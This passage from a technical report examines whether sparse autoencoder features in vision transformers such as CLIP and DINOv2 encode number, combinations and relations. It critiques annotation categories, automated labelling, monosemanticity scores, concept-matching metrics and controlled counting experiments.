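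In all three models, features shift with depth in a similar way, from colours and lines towards objects and semantic content. DINOv2 was trained without text, so this broad progression evidently doesn't depend on language. Because of how the categories are defined, the ratings don't show whether the same is true for number or relations.

There are eleven: line, shape, colour, texture, object, semantic, background, positional, miscellaneous, polysemantic and uninterpretable. "Object" requires a concrete, identifiable thing, such as the sky or a dog's nose. "Semantic" covers any consistent high-level concept, even one that no single word describes. None of the eleven is for number, combination or relation, so features of these kinds would end up scattered:

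| Possible feature | Plausible categories | What the category leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated identical animals | Texture, object or semantic | "Texture" includes any repetitive pattern |
| A mother with her young | Object or semantic | Whether both animals have to be present |
| The space between two objects | Semantic, miscellaneous or uninterpretable | That the feature depends on two things |
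| Grass, but only around a visible rabbit | Background | The dependence on the rabbit |
| Brazil, as a city, a flag and a pavement | Semantic or polysemantic | Whether the annotator recognised the theme |

The last row matters because "polysemantic" is meant for features whose images fall into distinct groups. The images for a country feature also fall into distinct groups, and only someone who knows what connects the groups will call the feature semantic. The background category has a similar problem. It covers features that fire on everything except the main object, which is also how Fel and colleagues describe their "Elsewhere" concepts, so some of these features may be combinations. The study traces one of CLIP's features, for background at the bottom of the image, to earlier features for position and for objects.

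We therefore can't tell from the published proportions how common compositional features are. A rise in "semantic" features with depth is compatible with hundreds of features for relations or with none. The written interpretations could be more informative, and the researchers announced that they would release all 6,600. Searching them for words such as "multiple", "between" and "holding" would give a first estimate of how common compositional features are, or at least of how often annotators described features in these terms.

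A few of the paper's feature descriptions suggest quantity. According to the researchers, one feature in CLIP's layer 6 responds to multiple round objects. It appears in their analysis of how the model recognises a tennis ball, between a layer-5 feature for a round object and a layer-7 feature for balls. In DINOv2, features in layers 5 and 6 respond to the round, repeated keys of a typewriter. But both descriptions would also fit features for a texture made of round shapes, and the paper doesn't test whether the CLIP feature responds differently to one ball than to several.

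The researchers tested the curve features by generating images with curves at many angles and recording each feature's highest activation at each angle. Every curve feature in the second layer responded to a particular angle, and together they covered the full circle. For position, the researchers measured how much a patch's location reveals about whether a feature fires there. The features that scored above a threshold together covered the whole image. The evidence for the labels "curve at this angle" and "top left corner" is therefore much stronger than the evidence for "multiple round objects", even though all three began as descriptions of images.

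### Patterns that are easier to see than to state

The researchers say that vision features are often hard to put into words. For some, they could not find a concise description even though the top images or patches showed a clearer pattern. They therefore presented many features through pictures. They object to automated labelling partly because methods built on CLIP choose from a fixed list of concepts.

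This point is fair for curves, textures and odd spatial arrangements, but it applies less to number, since every annotator knows short words like "three" and "several". Relations are somewhere in between. "Eating" is easy to say, but a feature for the space between two upright objects of similar height takes a whole phrase to describe, and an annotator might settle for "objects".

A pattern that nobody can state is also hard to check. Two people can look at the same 16 images and both report a clear pattern, even if one sees dogs in pairs and the other sees dogs facing each other. They would discover the disagreement only by predicting which new images activate the feature. Cross-checking among annotators helps make labels consistent, but it does not catch a mistake they all make, such as confusing repeated texture with number. The researchers acknowledge that annotation is subjective and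 that they may have missed subtle concepts.

### Local and image-wide features in one layer

Layer averages can also hide differences between the features within a layer. Ro and colleagues measured the information scope of features, meaning how much of the image a feature draws on. They divided each dictionary into local and image-wide features by their scores on the shifted-crop test, setting the cut-off between the main peak of low scores and the peaks above it.

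In three CLIP models, the image-wide group contained 7,247 of 24,576 features (29 per cent), 4,881 of 32,768 (15 per cent) and 10,445 of 32,768 (32 per cent). The cut-offs differed (0.14, 0.20 and 0.13 respectively), so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. They also don't show how scope changes with depth, because the SAEs came from one late layer per model.

The image-wide features are active mainly on outlier tokens, a small number of patch tokens with unusually large vectors. Earlier work found that these tokens lose detail about their own patch and carry information about the whole image. In the smallest CLIP model, the image-wide group's average activation was 83.45 on outlier tokens and 1.66 on other tokens. Ro and colleagues found a similar division of features in DINOv2, SigLIP 2 and DeiT3, a supervised ViT.

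In the displayed examples, the top images for local features have an obvious subject, while those for image-wide features are often less coherent, though some clearly belong together. A concept such as "exactly three" depends on the whole image, so its feature could well be image-wide. Raters would then tend to rate it lower, even in a late layer with a high average rating. But image-wide features needn't be compositional, since some may respond to lighting or blur.

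To test what each group contributes, Ro and colleagues subtracted its features from the patch tokens and trained simple linear classifiers on what was left. The smallest CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy rose from 74.82 per cent to 75.54 without the image-wide features and fell to 64.86 without the local ones. On a task that assigns a category to every pixel, the score was 25.87 with all features, 26.02 without the image-wide group and 11.65 without the local group. The local group is more than twice as large in this model, which probably explains part of the difference. In the CLIP model with the highest input resolution, removing either group improved ImageNet accuracy, from 80.69 per cent to 82.11 without the image-wide features and to 82.89 without the local ones.

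It would be wrong to call the image-wide features useless. Ro and colleagues suggest that they hold information that is hard for a linear classifier to use when mixed with local information. The tasks are also poor tests for compositional concepts. Knowing that there are three dogs doesn't help to name the breed, so a feature for "three" could disappear without lowering ImageNet accuracy.

### How features move between layers during training

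All these comparisons use fully trained models. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026, *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*) followed features through 300 epochs, or passes over the training data, in a very small, supervised 12-layer ViT. They trained SAEs with 960 features on the [CLS] token at different layers and epochs. To find the same feature at other layers and epochs, they compared how features rank the same images.

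There are two ways to look. One is to apply the feature's original encoder to activations from another layer or epoch. The other is to find the most similar feature in an SAE trained there. Järve and colleagues keep the higher of the two rank correlations, $S_\ell$ for layer $\ell$, and discard layers where it falls below half of the feature's best match elsewhere. At each epoch, the feature's position is then a weighted average over the remaining layers:

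$$m = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, e^{S_\ell}}{\sum_\ell e^{S_\ell}}$$

Suppose a feature is equally detectable in layers 8 and 9 early on, and in layers 6 and 7 at the end. Its position moves from 8.5 to 6.5, a drift of −2. Järve and colleagues count a feature as migrated if it drifts by more than one layer and isn't spread widely over the network. The weights vary little, since a layer with a correlation of 0.9 counts only about one and a half times as much as a layer with 0.5, so the result depends heavily on which layers pass the threshold.

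Few features moved to deeper layers, at most 4 per cent of those from any one layer and epoch. More moved to earlier layers, especially early in training, and the average drift where it was strongest was about 2.5 layers towards the input. The deeper layers settled first and most firmly. The layer where a concept is easiest to find therefore depends partly on how long the model has trained, and searching only the last layers could miss concepts that have become readable earlier in the network. It is uncertain how far this applies to CLIP or DINOv2, because the study covers only supervised training and did not repeat its runs with different random seeds. Its rank correlations are also sensitive to ties, which are common when a feature is zero on most images, so tracking would be least reliable for features that represent rare events.

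The study also sorted features by type, according to how their activation spreads over ImageNet's classes. Of the 825 features followed from the first epoch, 70 responded mainly to one class. Of the 1,406 followed from the last, 461 did, and another 42 responded to a small family of related classes. The study labelled the remaining 903, or 64 per cent, "other". That category would include a feature for three dogs of any breed or for one animal eating another, as well as features that nobody could interpret. Järve and colleagues saw no notable connection between a feature's type and how it moved.

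Late features had high label entropy when the model trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but when it trained on a version with ten broad classes, early features had higher entropy than late ones. Järve and colleagues think the size of the dictionary may be responsible, because 960 features are too few for each of the 1,000 classes to have its own. Some features would have to cover several classes, whether or not those classes share a concept. This is less of a concern for Fry's dictionary, which had about 65 features for every ImageNet class.

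## Labels from activations and how well they predict

A label, unlike a rating, implies which other images should activate the feature, so researchers can check it by using it to predict activations on new images. These checks are most needed for concepts of number, combination and relation, where several labels usually fit the images that activate the feature most strongly.

### Five labels for the same sixteen images

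Suppose the 16 top images of a feature all show several identical animals, as with Fry's "repeated identical animals or people". The feature might respond to something simpler than that label suggests: more than one object, repetition of any kind, animals that live in herds, dense texture, or family groups. These labels predict different responses to the following images:

| Test image | More than one object | Repetition | Herd animals | Dense texture | Family group |
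|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cup beside a shoe | On | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| Four identical cups, far apart on a bare table | On | On | Off | Off | Off |
| One sheep alone on snow | Off | Off | On | Off | Off |
| A close-up of moss | Off | Off | Off | On | Off |
| A bear with her cub on snow | On | Off | Off | Off | On |

Any two of the labels give different predictions for at least one image. For example, the cup and shoe distinguish "more than one object" from "repetition", and the lone sheep distinguishes "herd animals" from "family group". If the feature stays off for all five images, it may activate only when several conditions are met at once, as Fry's label implies. Two identical cats at opposite ends of a bare floor would then be a good next test.

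Collecting more top images is a poor substitute for tests like these. Suppose a feature responds to identical animals and ignores the background, but 95 per cent of the images with identical animals also show grass. If the top 16 are a random draw from those images, the probability that all of them show grass is $0.95^{16}$, or 0.44. With 25 images the probability is still 0.28, and it only falls below 0.05 with 59 images. If grass raises the activation even slightly, images without grass will rank lower and be even harder to find.

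Real features show the same ambiguity. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) looked for the feature that best fitted the label "sports ball" in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. The four images that activated it most strongly all had to do with tennis, but one showed no ball, so the feature may well represent tennis instead. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature whose top images show birds with pale tail feathers. The feature could have encoded the tail's pose, its prominence or the bird's flight. Strengthening the feature and turning the result back into an image made the tail whiter, which suggests that the feature encodes colour.

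### Names from word lists and language models

Nobody can design tests by hand for tens of thousands of features, so researchers have developed methods that label them automatically. One approach uses CLIP, which scores how well a text matches an image. CLIP-Dissect (2023) scores every entry in a word list against every image in a collection, then labels each feature with the entry whose scores most closely follow the feature's activations.

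The list can include phrases such as "three dogs" or "a snake eating a frog", so in principle this method can express number and relations. But it can only return phrases on the list, as Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) note in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. CLIP must also score competing phrases differently. If it gives "a snake eating a frog" and "a frog eating a snake" nearly the same score on every image, the method can't determine which fits a feature. This problem is worse when the features also come from CLIP, because the labels will then have the same blind spots as the model they are meant to explain.

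Fry tried to label features more directly, by comparing their directions with the text encoder's output for ImageNet's class names. Neither the SAE's encoder directions nor its decoder directions gave good labels, and shifting them by the decoder bias didn't help. This is weak evidence against the approach, because Fry spent less than a day on it. It may have failed because the SAE's input came from an internal layer, whereas CLIP's training aligns only the final output with text. Even if it had worked, the labels would all have been class names, and ImageNet has no class for "several" or "eating".

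CLIP may not be a good way to judge finished labels either. Gu and colleagues had a language model describe 200 bird features from different sets of images. Adding images on which the feature was weak raised the descriptions' accuracy at predicting activations from 62.9 to 67.3 per cent, but CLIP's score for how well the descriptions matched the images barely changed, from 0.204 to 0.202. Plumage is an unusually fine-grained subject, so CLIP might do better with everyday objects.

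A vision-language model, which takes images and produces text, can label a feature without a word list. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 the 25 images that activate a feature most strongly and asks what pattern they share. The answer can be any phrase, including "several identical sheep" or "a bird feeding its chick". But the model gets only the top images, so it has no more evidence for choosing among rival labels than a human reader does. If it answers "a flock of sheep", the answer doesn't show whether one sheep would have been enough to activate the feature. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* calls such labels correlation-based. It instead activates a feature on an empty image and has the language model describe the feature.

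### Logical formulas over annotated concepts

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) describes a neuron with a logical formula, such as "dog AND leash", instead of a phrase. The method needs images in which someone has marked where each concept appears. It converts the neuron's activations into a mask $M$, which marks the places where the activation exceeds a threshold, and combines the concept masks into a mask $L$ for the formula. The score is the overlap between the two, called intersection over union:

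$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

Trying every formula would take too long. With 1,000 concepts and three ways to join them (AND, OR, AND NOT), there are about 9 billion ways to write a formula with three different concepts. The method therefore uses beam search, which starts from single concepts, then repeatedly adds one concept to each of the ten best formulas and keeps the ten best results. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that beam search may miss the best formula. It could do so when the formula's parts fit poorly on their own.

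The same idea works for whole images, which suits features of the [CLS] token. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 images show a dog, 40 show a leash and 30 show both. A true conjunction feature fires only on those 30. The formula "dog" scores 30/100, or 0.30, "leash" scores 30/40, or 0.75, and "dog AND leash" scores 1.

The score depends on the threshold, however. The additive feature described earlier receives 1 from each part. If only activations near 2 count as firing, it also fires on exactly the 30 images with both parts, so "dog AND leash" again scores 1. Like a grid of top images, a high threshold hides the feature's weaker response to images with only one part.

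*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) fits a separate formula to each range of activations, which can avoid this problem. For the additive feature, the range around 1 contains 70 images with only a dog and 10 with only a leash. "Dog AND NOT leash" covers 70 of these 80 images and scores 0.875, which shows that the feature also responds when there is no leash. The conjunction feature has no such range, because it is off whenever either part is missing.

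Formulas therefore suit combinations well if researchers apply them to whole images. The original method applies AND to each location separately. "White AND cat" works there because the same pixels can be both, but "dog AND leash" matches almost no pixels.

Number is harder to express, because "dog AND dog" means the same as "dog", and the usual search doesn't allow a concept to appear twice. Relations have a similar problem, because "snake AND frog" means the same as "frog AND snake". A formula can express a number or a relation only if the annotated concepts already include it, as "three dogs" or "snake eating frog", so the logical operators don't help.

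*CoSy* (2024) notes that the method requires datasets with outlined objects and applies mainly to neurons in convolutional networks. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses a model instead of people to outline the objects, and lets users add or remove concepts after seeing the first results. A user could add "group of dogs", but the formula would be only as reliable as the model's ability to tell a group of dogs from one large dog.

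### Predicting which of two images activates a feature more

A good label should predict a feature's activations on images that weren't used to choose the label. Gu and colleagues built a benchmark to test this. They trained SAEs on patch tokens from DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, and randomly chose 1,000 features for each combination of model and dataset. For each feature, they found five pairs of images that the vision model represents very similarly overall but that differ strongly in the feature's activation. They then gave GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, an explanation of the feature and asked it to pick the image in each pair with the higher activation. Random guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

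The explanation was either a sentence that the same model had written after seeing the top images, or the images themselves. In some conditions, the researchers added images with low activations. In others, they also added edited reconstructions, which show how an image changes when the feature is weaker or stronger. The table gives the accuracy in per cent on ImageNet and on NABirds, a collection of bird photographs:

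| Explanation | NABirds, DINOv3 | NABirds, SigLIP 2 | ImageNet, DINOv3 | ImageNet, SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 62.8 | 59.8 | 74.1 | 71.1 |
| Top images | 66.3 | 61.0 | 74.7 | 71.8 |
| Top and low-activation images | 73.0 | 67.9 | 76.9 | 73.5 |
| Top and low-activation images, edited reconstructions | 74.8 | 69.2 | 76.2 | 73.9 |

All of these results are well above chance, so the explanations are informative, but they leave a lot out. An evaluator that reliably answered about a quarter of the pairs and chose at random on the rest would score 62.8 per cent, and one that reliably answered about half would score 74.8 per cent. The small differences on ImageNet deserve less weight. With 5,000 pairs, chance alone moves an accuracy by about 0.6 points, and probably more, because each feature contributes five pairs.

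Low-activation images helped most, adding 6.7 points for DINOv3 on NABirds, compared with 1.8 for the edited reconstructions. This fits the argument about rival labels, since an image without the feature can rule out a label that every top image supports. The researchers used the images with the lowest activations, which needn't resemble the top images. Near misses, such as two animals side by side without one eating the other, might help more.

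Text did worse than images in every column. In a smaller comparison with 200 features, the gap between images and a sentence written from the same images grew from 0.5 points with top images alone to 5.8 with all the evidence. Gu and colleagues attribute this to how little a single sentence can convey. This limit should matter less for number, since "three birds" is a short phrase. But their instructions to the writer listed colour, texture, shape, location, body part and "semantic properties" as things to mention and left out number and relations, so the writer may have been less likely to describe those two.

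The benchmark may also have excluded many of the features relevant to this report. Gu and colleagues removed features that fire on more than 0.1 per cent of images (although an appendix puts the threshold for a frequent feature at 1 per cent) and features with more than 20 per cent of their activation on the background. A feature for "several animals" could easily fire on more than one image in 1,000. The background filter would remove the "Elsewhere" features of Fel and colleagues, and perhaps image-wide features whose activation falls outside the main object. The reported accuracies therefore describe mostly local, fairly rare features, and accuracies for number or relation features could be higher or lower.

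The choice of pairs matters as much as the choice of features. Suppose a feature responds to three dogs and someone labels it "dog". If four out of five pairs contrast three dogs with no dogs, and the rest contrast three dogs with one, predictions from this label will be correct for all of the first group and, by chance, half of the second, giving an accuracy of 90 per cent. Gu and colleagues reduce this problem by pairing similar images, but they don't ensure that the images in a pair differ in only one respect.

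Chiaburu and colleagues adapted a test from research on language models, in which a label is used to predict a feature's activation on every part of an image. One language model reads captions of the separate parts of five top images, along with the feature's activation on each part, and proposes a label. The same model or another then uses the label to predict activations on five other top images and five random ones. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. A user study supported the method, but the test is poorly suited to features that depend on number. Captions of separate parts may mention a dog several times whether the image shows three dogs or one large one. The random images are also easy, because the label "dog" correctly predicts no activation on most of them even if the feature needs three dogs. In addition, most images in the study's datasets show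 a single object.

A label can predict a feature's activations well even if the feature has no single meaning. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) notes that a feature for five unrelated concepts can get a high score if the explanation lists all five. This makes it hard to tell from the score whether a feature represents an abstract theme or a list of specific things. The label "Rio's skyline, the Brazilian flag and the Copacabana pavement" may predict a Brazil feature's activations as well as the label "Brazil" does, unless the test includes something Brazilian that isn't on the list.

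### Scores based on image similarity

The MonoSemanticity score, the similarity measure mentioned earlier, doesn't need a label. To compute it, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* first rescales the activations of feature $k$, so that its weakest image gets 0 and its strongest gets 1. If $\tilde a^k_n$ is the rescaled activation on image $n$, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between DINOv2's vectors for images $n$ and $m$, the score is

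$$\mathrm{MS}_k = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a^k_n\, \tilde a^k_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a^k_n\, \tilde a^k_m}$$

This is an average similarity over all pairs of images, weighted toward pairs in which both images activate the feature strongly.

The formula could heavily penalize a true counting feature. Suppose such a feature fires equally on four images of three dogs, four of three cups and four of three boats, and on nothing else. Suppose also that two images have a similarity of 0.8 if they share a subject and 0.1 if they don't. Of the 66 pairs, 18 share a subject, so the score is (18 × 0.8 + 48 × 0.1)/66, or 0.29. A dog feature that fires equally on 12 images of dogs would score 0.8. A feature that fires on the same mix of dogs, cups and boats regardless of their number would also score 0.29. If the counting feature fired on one image each of 12 different subjects, its score would fall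 to 0.1, even though it would be a better counting feature.

The claim that the score penalises counting features is an inference from the formula, and it depends on how DINOv2 represents images. If DINOv2 represented all pictures of three things similarly, the counting feature would score higher than the mixed one. A simple check would be to measure how similar DINOv2's representations of three dogs are to those of three cups and to those of one cup. If the two similarities are about the same, the score can't reflect that images show the same number of objects.

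*Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) acknowledges a related weakness in a different score, which uses ImageNet classes as concepts and so may miss features that cut across classes, such as those for textures or parts. The paper suggests a similarity-based score as an independent test. This would probably help with textures, since images with the same texture look alike, but it would help less with number. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a score that uses neither concept labels nor an external image model. This would remove the dependence on DINOv2, though it is unclear whether it would score counting features any better.

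In a study with 71 participants and 1,000 questions, people chose between two sets of images, and the majority picked the set with the higher MonoSemanticity score 82.8 per cent of the time. Agreement rose from 56.6 per cent for pairs with nearly equal scores to 100 per cent for pairs with the largest differences. But people judging by appearance would probably also find 16 koalas more focused than a mixture of three dogs, three cups and three boats. The study therefore supports the score as a measure of visual similarity, which is different from whether a feature represents a single concept.

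When the SAE was 64 times wider than the layer, its best feature scored 1.00 at every layer tested. A feature that fires on only two nearly identical photographs would also score 1.00, so these high scores may partly reflect how rarely some features fire. Sparser SAEs scored higher overall but reconstructed the activations less well. The SAE explained 31.3 per cent of the variance with one active feature per image, compared with 74.9 per cent with 50. Choosing an SAE by this score alone would favour narrow features and could lose information about number or relations.

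Chiaburu and colleagues found that established measures of SAE quality, including the MonoSemanticity score, did not correlate with their prediction test or with one another. A good result on one measure is evidently little help in predicting results on the others, though this doesn't show which measure is right.

### Matching features to concepts that people annotated

Klotz and colleagues avoided both generated labels and image similarity by using existing human annotations. For birds they used CUB, a dataset with 312 attributes such as "striped breast", and for everyday scenes they used COCO's 80 kinds of object. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on the [CLS] tokens of CLIP and DINOv2. For each concept, they looked for the feature that fires on the images with the concept and stays off elsewhere, as measured by the F1 score:

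$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision, $P$, is the number of images that both activate the feature and have the concept, divided by the number that activate the feature. Recall, $R$, is the same number divided by the number of images that have the concept.

An SAE may split one concept across several features, so Klotz and colleagues also matched concepts to small groups of features. Their algorithm starts with the best feature and adds others that cover the images still missing, until the match stops improving. Groups of up to three features consistently did better than single features. Both did worse than classifiers trained directly on the model's activations, so single features and small groups recovered only part of the information about these concepts.

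The algorithm joins the features in a group with OR, which suits a concept such as "horse" if one feature covers brown horses and another covers white ones. It doesn't suit concepts that need two features at once. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images show dogs, 100 show groups of three things, and 20 show three dogs. A "dog" feature has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.2 for "three dogs", which gives an F1 of 0.33. Adding a "three" feature with OR lowers the F1 to 0.20. Joining the two with AND would give a perfect match. The algorithm would give "three dogs" a low score even though the SAE had both of the features needed to identify them.

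Some matches were wrong for attributes that combine a colour with a body part. The features matched to "orange upperparts" fired most strongly on orange birds, but three of the four top images showed orange on the underside, so the features had apparently captured the colour without its location. For "purple underparts", none of the four top images showed the attribute. Klotz and colleagues blame the attribute's rarity in the dataset, which would be an even greater problem for scenes of one animal eating another.

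A good match could also come from a confound, so the researchers made pairs of images that were meant to differ in one respect only. An image generator changed one attribute of a bird or removed one kind of object from a scene. After checks, 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs remained. The TAPAScore measures whether the matched features respond as they should:

$$\mathrm{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\mathrm{add}} - \Delta_{\mathrm{rem}}$$

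Each $\Delta$ is the average change in whether the features matched to a concept fire when an edit adds or removes that concept. If the features for "spotted breast" switch on in 60 per cent of the pairs that add spots, and the features for "solid breast" switch off in 50 per cent of the same pairs, the score is 0.6 − (−0.5), or 1.1. The scene pairs involve only removals, so their maximum score is 1.

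The TAPAScore fell to nearly zero for untrained SAEs and for random activations, and the matching score also fell clearly. The MonoSemanticity score hardly distinguished these cases from trained SAEs. Klotz and colleagues averaged it over all features, though its designers meant it mainly for individual ones. Still, a high average is poor evidence that an SAE has learned meaningful concepts.

Matching and the response to edits did not always improve together. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's activations for birds, matching improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, but the TAPAScore peaked early and then dropped sharply. A larger dictionary gives more chances to find a feature that happens to correlate with a concept. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, but they base this advice on concepts that people had already annotated. A feature for an unusual relation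 might appear only in a larger dictionary.

The edits were also imperfect. The researchers rechecked a sample of bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter and rejected 10.7 per cent of it. Features matched to attributes that an edit should not have changed still switched on or off in about 21 per cent of cases for birds and 12 per cent for scenes.

Neither set of concepts includes number or relations, but the method could test number without new annotations. COCO marks every object separately, so "three or more of the same object" is easy to compute for each image and could be used like any other concept. The scene edits remove every instance of the chosen object, which tests whether a feature responds to the object's presence. Removing only one of three dogs would test whether the feature responds to their number.

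## Counting tested with controlled images

Researchers who draw the test images themselves can vary number separately from area, texture and the other properties that vary with it in photographs. To test a candidate such as Fry's feature for repeated animals, they would draw one to six objects, record the feature's activation for many random arrangements of each number, and plot the average activation against the number.

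### What to hold fixed

No single set of images can hold everything except number fixed. If each object covers an area $a$, then $N$ objects cover $A = Na$. The total area grows with number if the objects keep their size, and the objects shrink if the total area stays the same. Spacing poses a similar problem, since a larger group has to either spread out or become denser. The test therefore needs several series of images:

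| Held fixed | What still changes with number | Simpler feature that could follow number |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each object | Total area | Amount of object |
| Total area | Size of each object | Small objects or fine detail |
| Density and spacing | Extent of the group | Objects near the edge of the image |
| Outline of the group | Density and spacing | Crowding |

A counting feature's activation should follow nearly the same curve in every series of images, whereas the activation of a feature that tracks how much of the image the objects cover will stay flat when their total area is constant. Researchers would then repeat the series with other kinds of object.

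Vision transformer patches complicate these tests because, as *Why MLLMs Struggle to Count* (2026) points out, when each disc lies in its own patch, the number of discs equals the number of occupied patches. With larger objects in random positions, the two numbers no longer match. For example, with 16-pixel patches, a 48-pixel-wide square occupies nine patches if it lines up with the grid and 16 if it is misaligned in both directions.

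### Some invented response curves

The activations in this table are invented. Each is an average over many images.

| Invented feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than one | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grows with number | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Exactly three | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Amount of object (object size fixed) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
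| Amount of object (total area fixed) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The growing feature and the amount-of-object feature respond identically as long as the objects keep their size. Only the series with a fixed total area separates them. The spread around each average also matters, because an average of 0.3 for four objects could mean a weak response to every image or a full response to three images in ten. In the second case, the feature is a poor detector of three objects.

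Summarising a curve with one number loses its shape. *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot* (2026) measures selectivity as the curve's standard deviation divided by its mean. The first three invented features score 0.45, 0.49 and 1.33, but the amount-of-object feature also scores 0.49 when object size is fixed. A feature that fires only for a single object would score 2.24. The study then classifies units above the 90th percentile as number-selective, a criterion that about a tenth of the units in any network would meet, even if the network did not encode number.

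### Number in the encoders of vision-language models

In *NumerosityVLM*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) drew 10,800 images for tests of this kind. The images show apples, butterflies or human figures on a white background, in 12 quantities from 1 to 100. In the baseline condition, every object is 50 pixels wide. A second condition fixes the total area, and a third roughly fixes the perimeter of the group's outline. Three more keep the baseline positions and sizes but remove texture, then shape, then colour.

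Fu and colleagues tested CLIP and six models that pass the output of a vision transformer to a language model. When the models chose among the 12 possible answers, accuracy ranged from 15.56 per cent for InternVL3-1B to 83.97 per cent for Qwen3VL-8B, and CLIP scored 20.39 per cent. Guessing would give about 8 per cent. CLIP was at a particular disadvantage because it shrinks each 1,024-pixel image to 224 pixels and divides it into only 49 patches, even when the image contains 100 objects. At that size, a baseline object is only 11 pixels wide, about a third of the width of a patch.

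Fixing the total area made the task easier. The average accuracy of the three weakest models rose from 20.19 to 32.20 per cent, perhaps because small groups now consisted of large, clearly visible objects. But object size also became a clue to number, since a single object was 500 pixels wide and objects in a group of 100 were each 50 pixels wide, so success in this condition alone would be weak evidence of counting.

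To find out where the models represent number, Fu and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer, using either the [CLS] token or the average of the patch tokens. The paper plots the probe accuracies but doesn't state the values in its text. Number was readable from the patch average in early layers of the vision encoder, while the [CLS] token was uninformative at first and caught up in deeper layers. By the end of the encoder, number was readable in both weak and strong models. The weak models, unlike the strong ones, lost this information in the later layers of the language model.

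The results for InternVL3-1B and InternVL3-8B fit this account. The two models use the same type of vision encoder with language models of different sizes, and they scored 15.56 and 77.21 per cent respectively. Their encoders may still differ, because InternVL3 trains vision and language together. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) also found that vision encoders represent small counts of nearby objects well, though not perfectly. The language model made a difference in that study too. In Ovis2.5, chance-corrected probe accuracy for objects ten metres away rose from 67.6 to 87.8 per cent between layers 12 and 16.

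Fu and colleagues caution that their probes provide correlational rather than causal evidence. They trained the probes only on the condition that replaces the objects with coloured dots and keeps the baseline sizes. Total area was therefore exactly proportional to number, so a probe could have given the right answers by measuring the amount of colour. The average of all patches would carry that information from the start, so the early signal may reflect area rather than number. Training a probe on these images and testing it on the images with a fixed total area would help to distinguish the two.

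### Squares, hexagons and covered area

Aota, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-trained Models Can Count (Almost)*, tested counting with a task that total area alone cannot solve. They drew up to 30 squares and up to 30 hexagons on a black background, all with the same area and in random orientations, and only one of the shapes had to be counted. They averaged the patch tokens of a frozen ViT and trained a small network with 128 hidden units to estimate the count from this average. They used 1,000 images for training and 300 for testing.

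They used four ViTs: AugReg, which had been fine-tuned on ImageNet's classes, CLIP, DINOv2, and MAE, which learned to fill in hidden patches. For comparison, they gave each network random weights. The table shows the average error, in objects, when the estimate comes from the last layer:

| Model | Squares only, trained | Squares only, random weights | All shapes, trained | All shapes, random weights |
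|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugReg | 0.83 | 5.02 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| CLIP | 0.95 | 5.04 | 1.31 | 0.23 |
| DINOv2 | 0.94 | 5.09 | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| MAE | 0.93 | 5.03 | 0.56 | 0.25 |

The untrained networks estimated the total better than the trained ones, probably because even random weights preserve how much of the image is covered. All the shapes have the same area, so the total is proportional to the covered area. For squares alone, the untrained networks' error was about five. Knowing the exact total and always guessing that half the shapes were squares would give an average error of about 5.2, so the untrained networks seem to have conveyed the amount but not the shape.

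Training added information about shape, which became readable at different depths. The error for squares first fell below one in AugReg's fourth layer and DINOv2's ninth. This still doesn't show that the models count. Every square is the same size, so the number of squares is proportional to the area they cover. It is also proportional to the number of square corners, so averaging patch features for those corners over the image could produce the same result.

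Another of the study's tasks separates number from area more directly, using discs with radii of 20 and 25 pixels, up to 50 of each. If all the discs fit in the image, the best straight-line estimate of their total number from the covered area would be off by about 3.6 on average. In the last layer, the untrained networks were off by 3.62 to 3.99. The trained CLIP was off by 3.66, no better than an estimate from area, although the same method had worked well for squares. AugReg and DINOv2 were both off by 2.28, and MAE by 1.24.

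The result also depends on how powerful the probe is. CLIP's error for the total fell from 3.66 to 2.42 when the probe had 1,024 hidden units instead of 128. The token average evidently contained more information about number than the smaller probe could extract. Aota and colleagues make the same point about counting discs of one size, which some of the models seem to encode in a more complex, nonlinear way.

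### A multiplicity feature in an image generator

*DifFRACT* reports a single feature that varies with the number of objects, but the feature is in FLUX.1, a text-to-image diffusion transformer, rather than in an image encoder. The paper's features come from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. FLUX.1 receives the number in words and then generates the picture, so a network that recognises objects in photographs may not have a similar feature.

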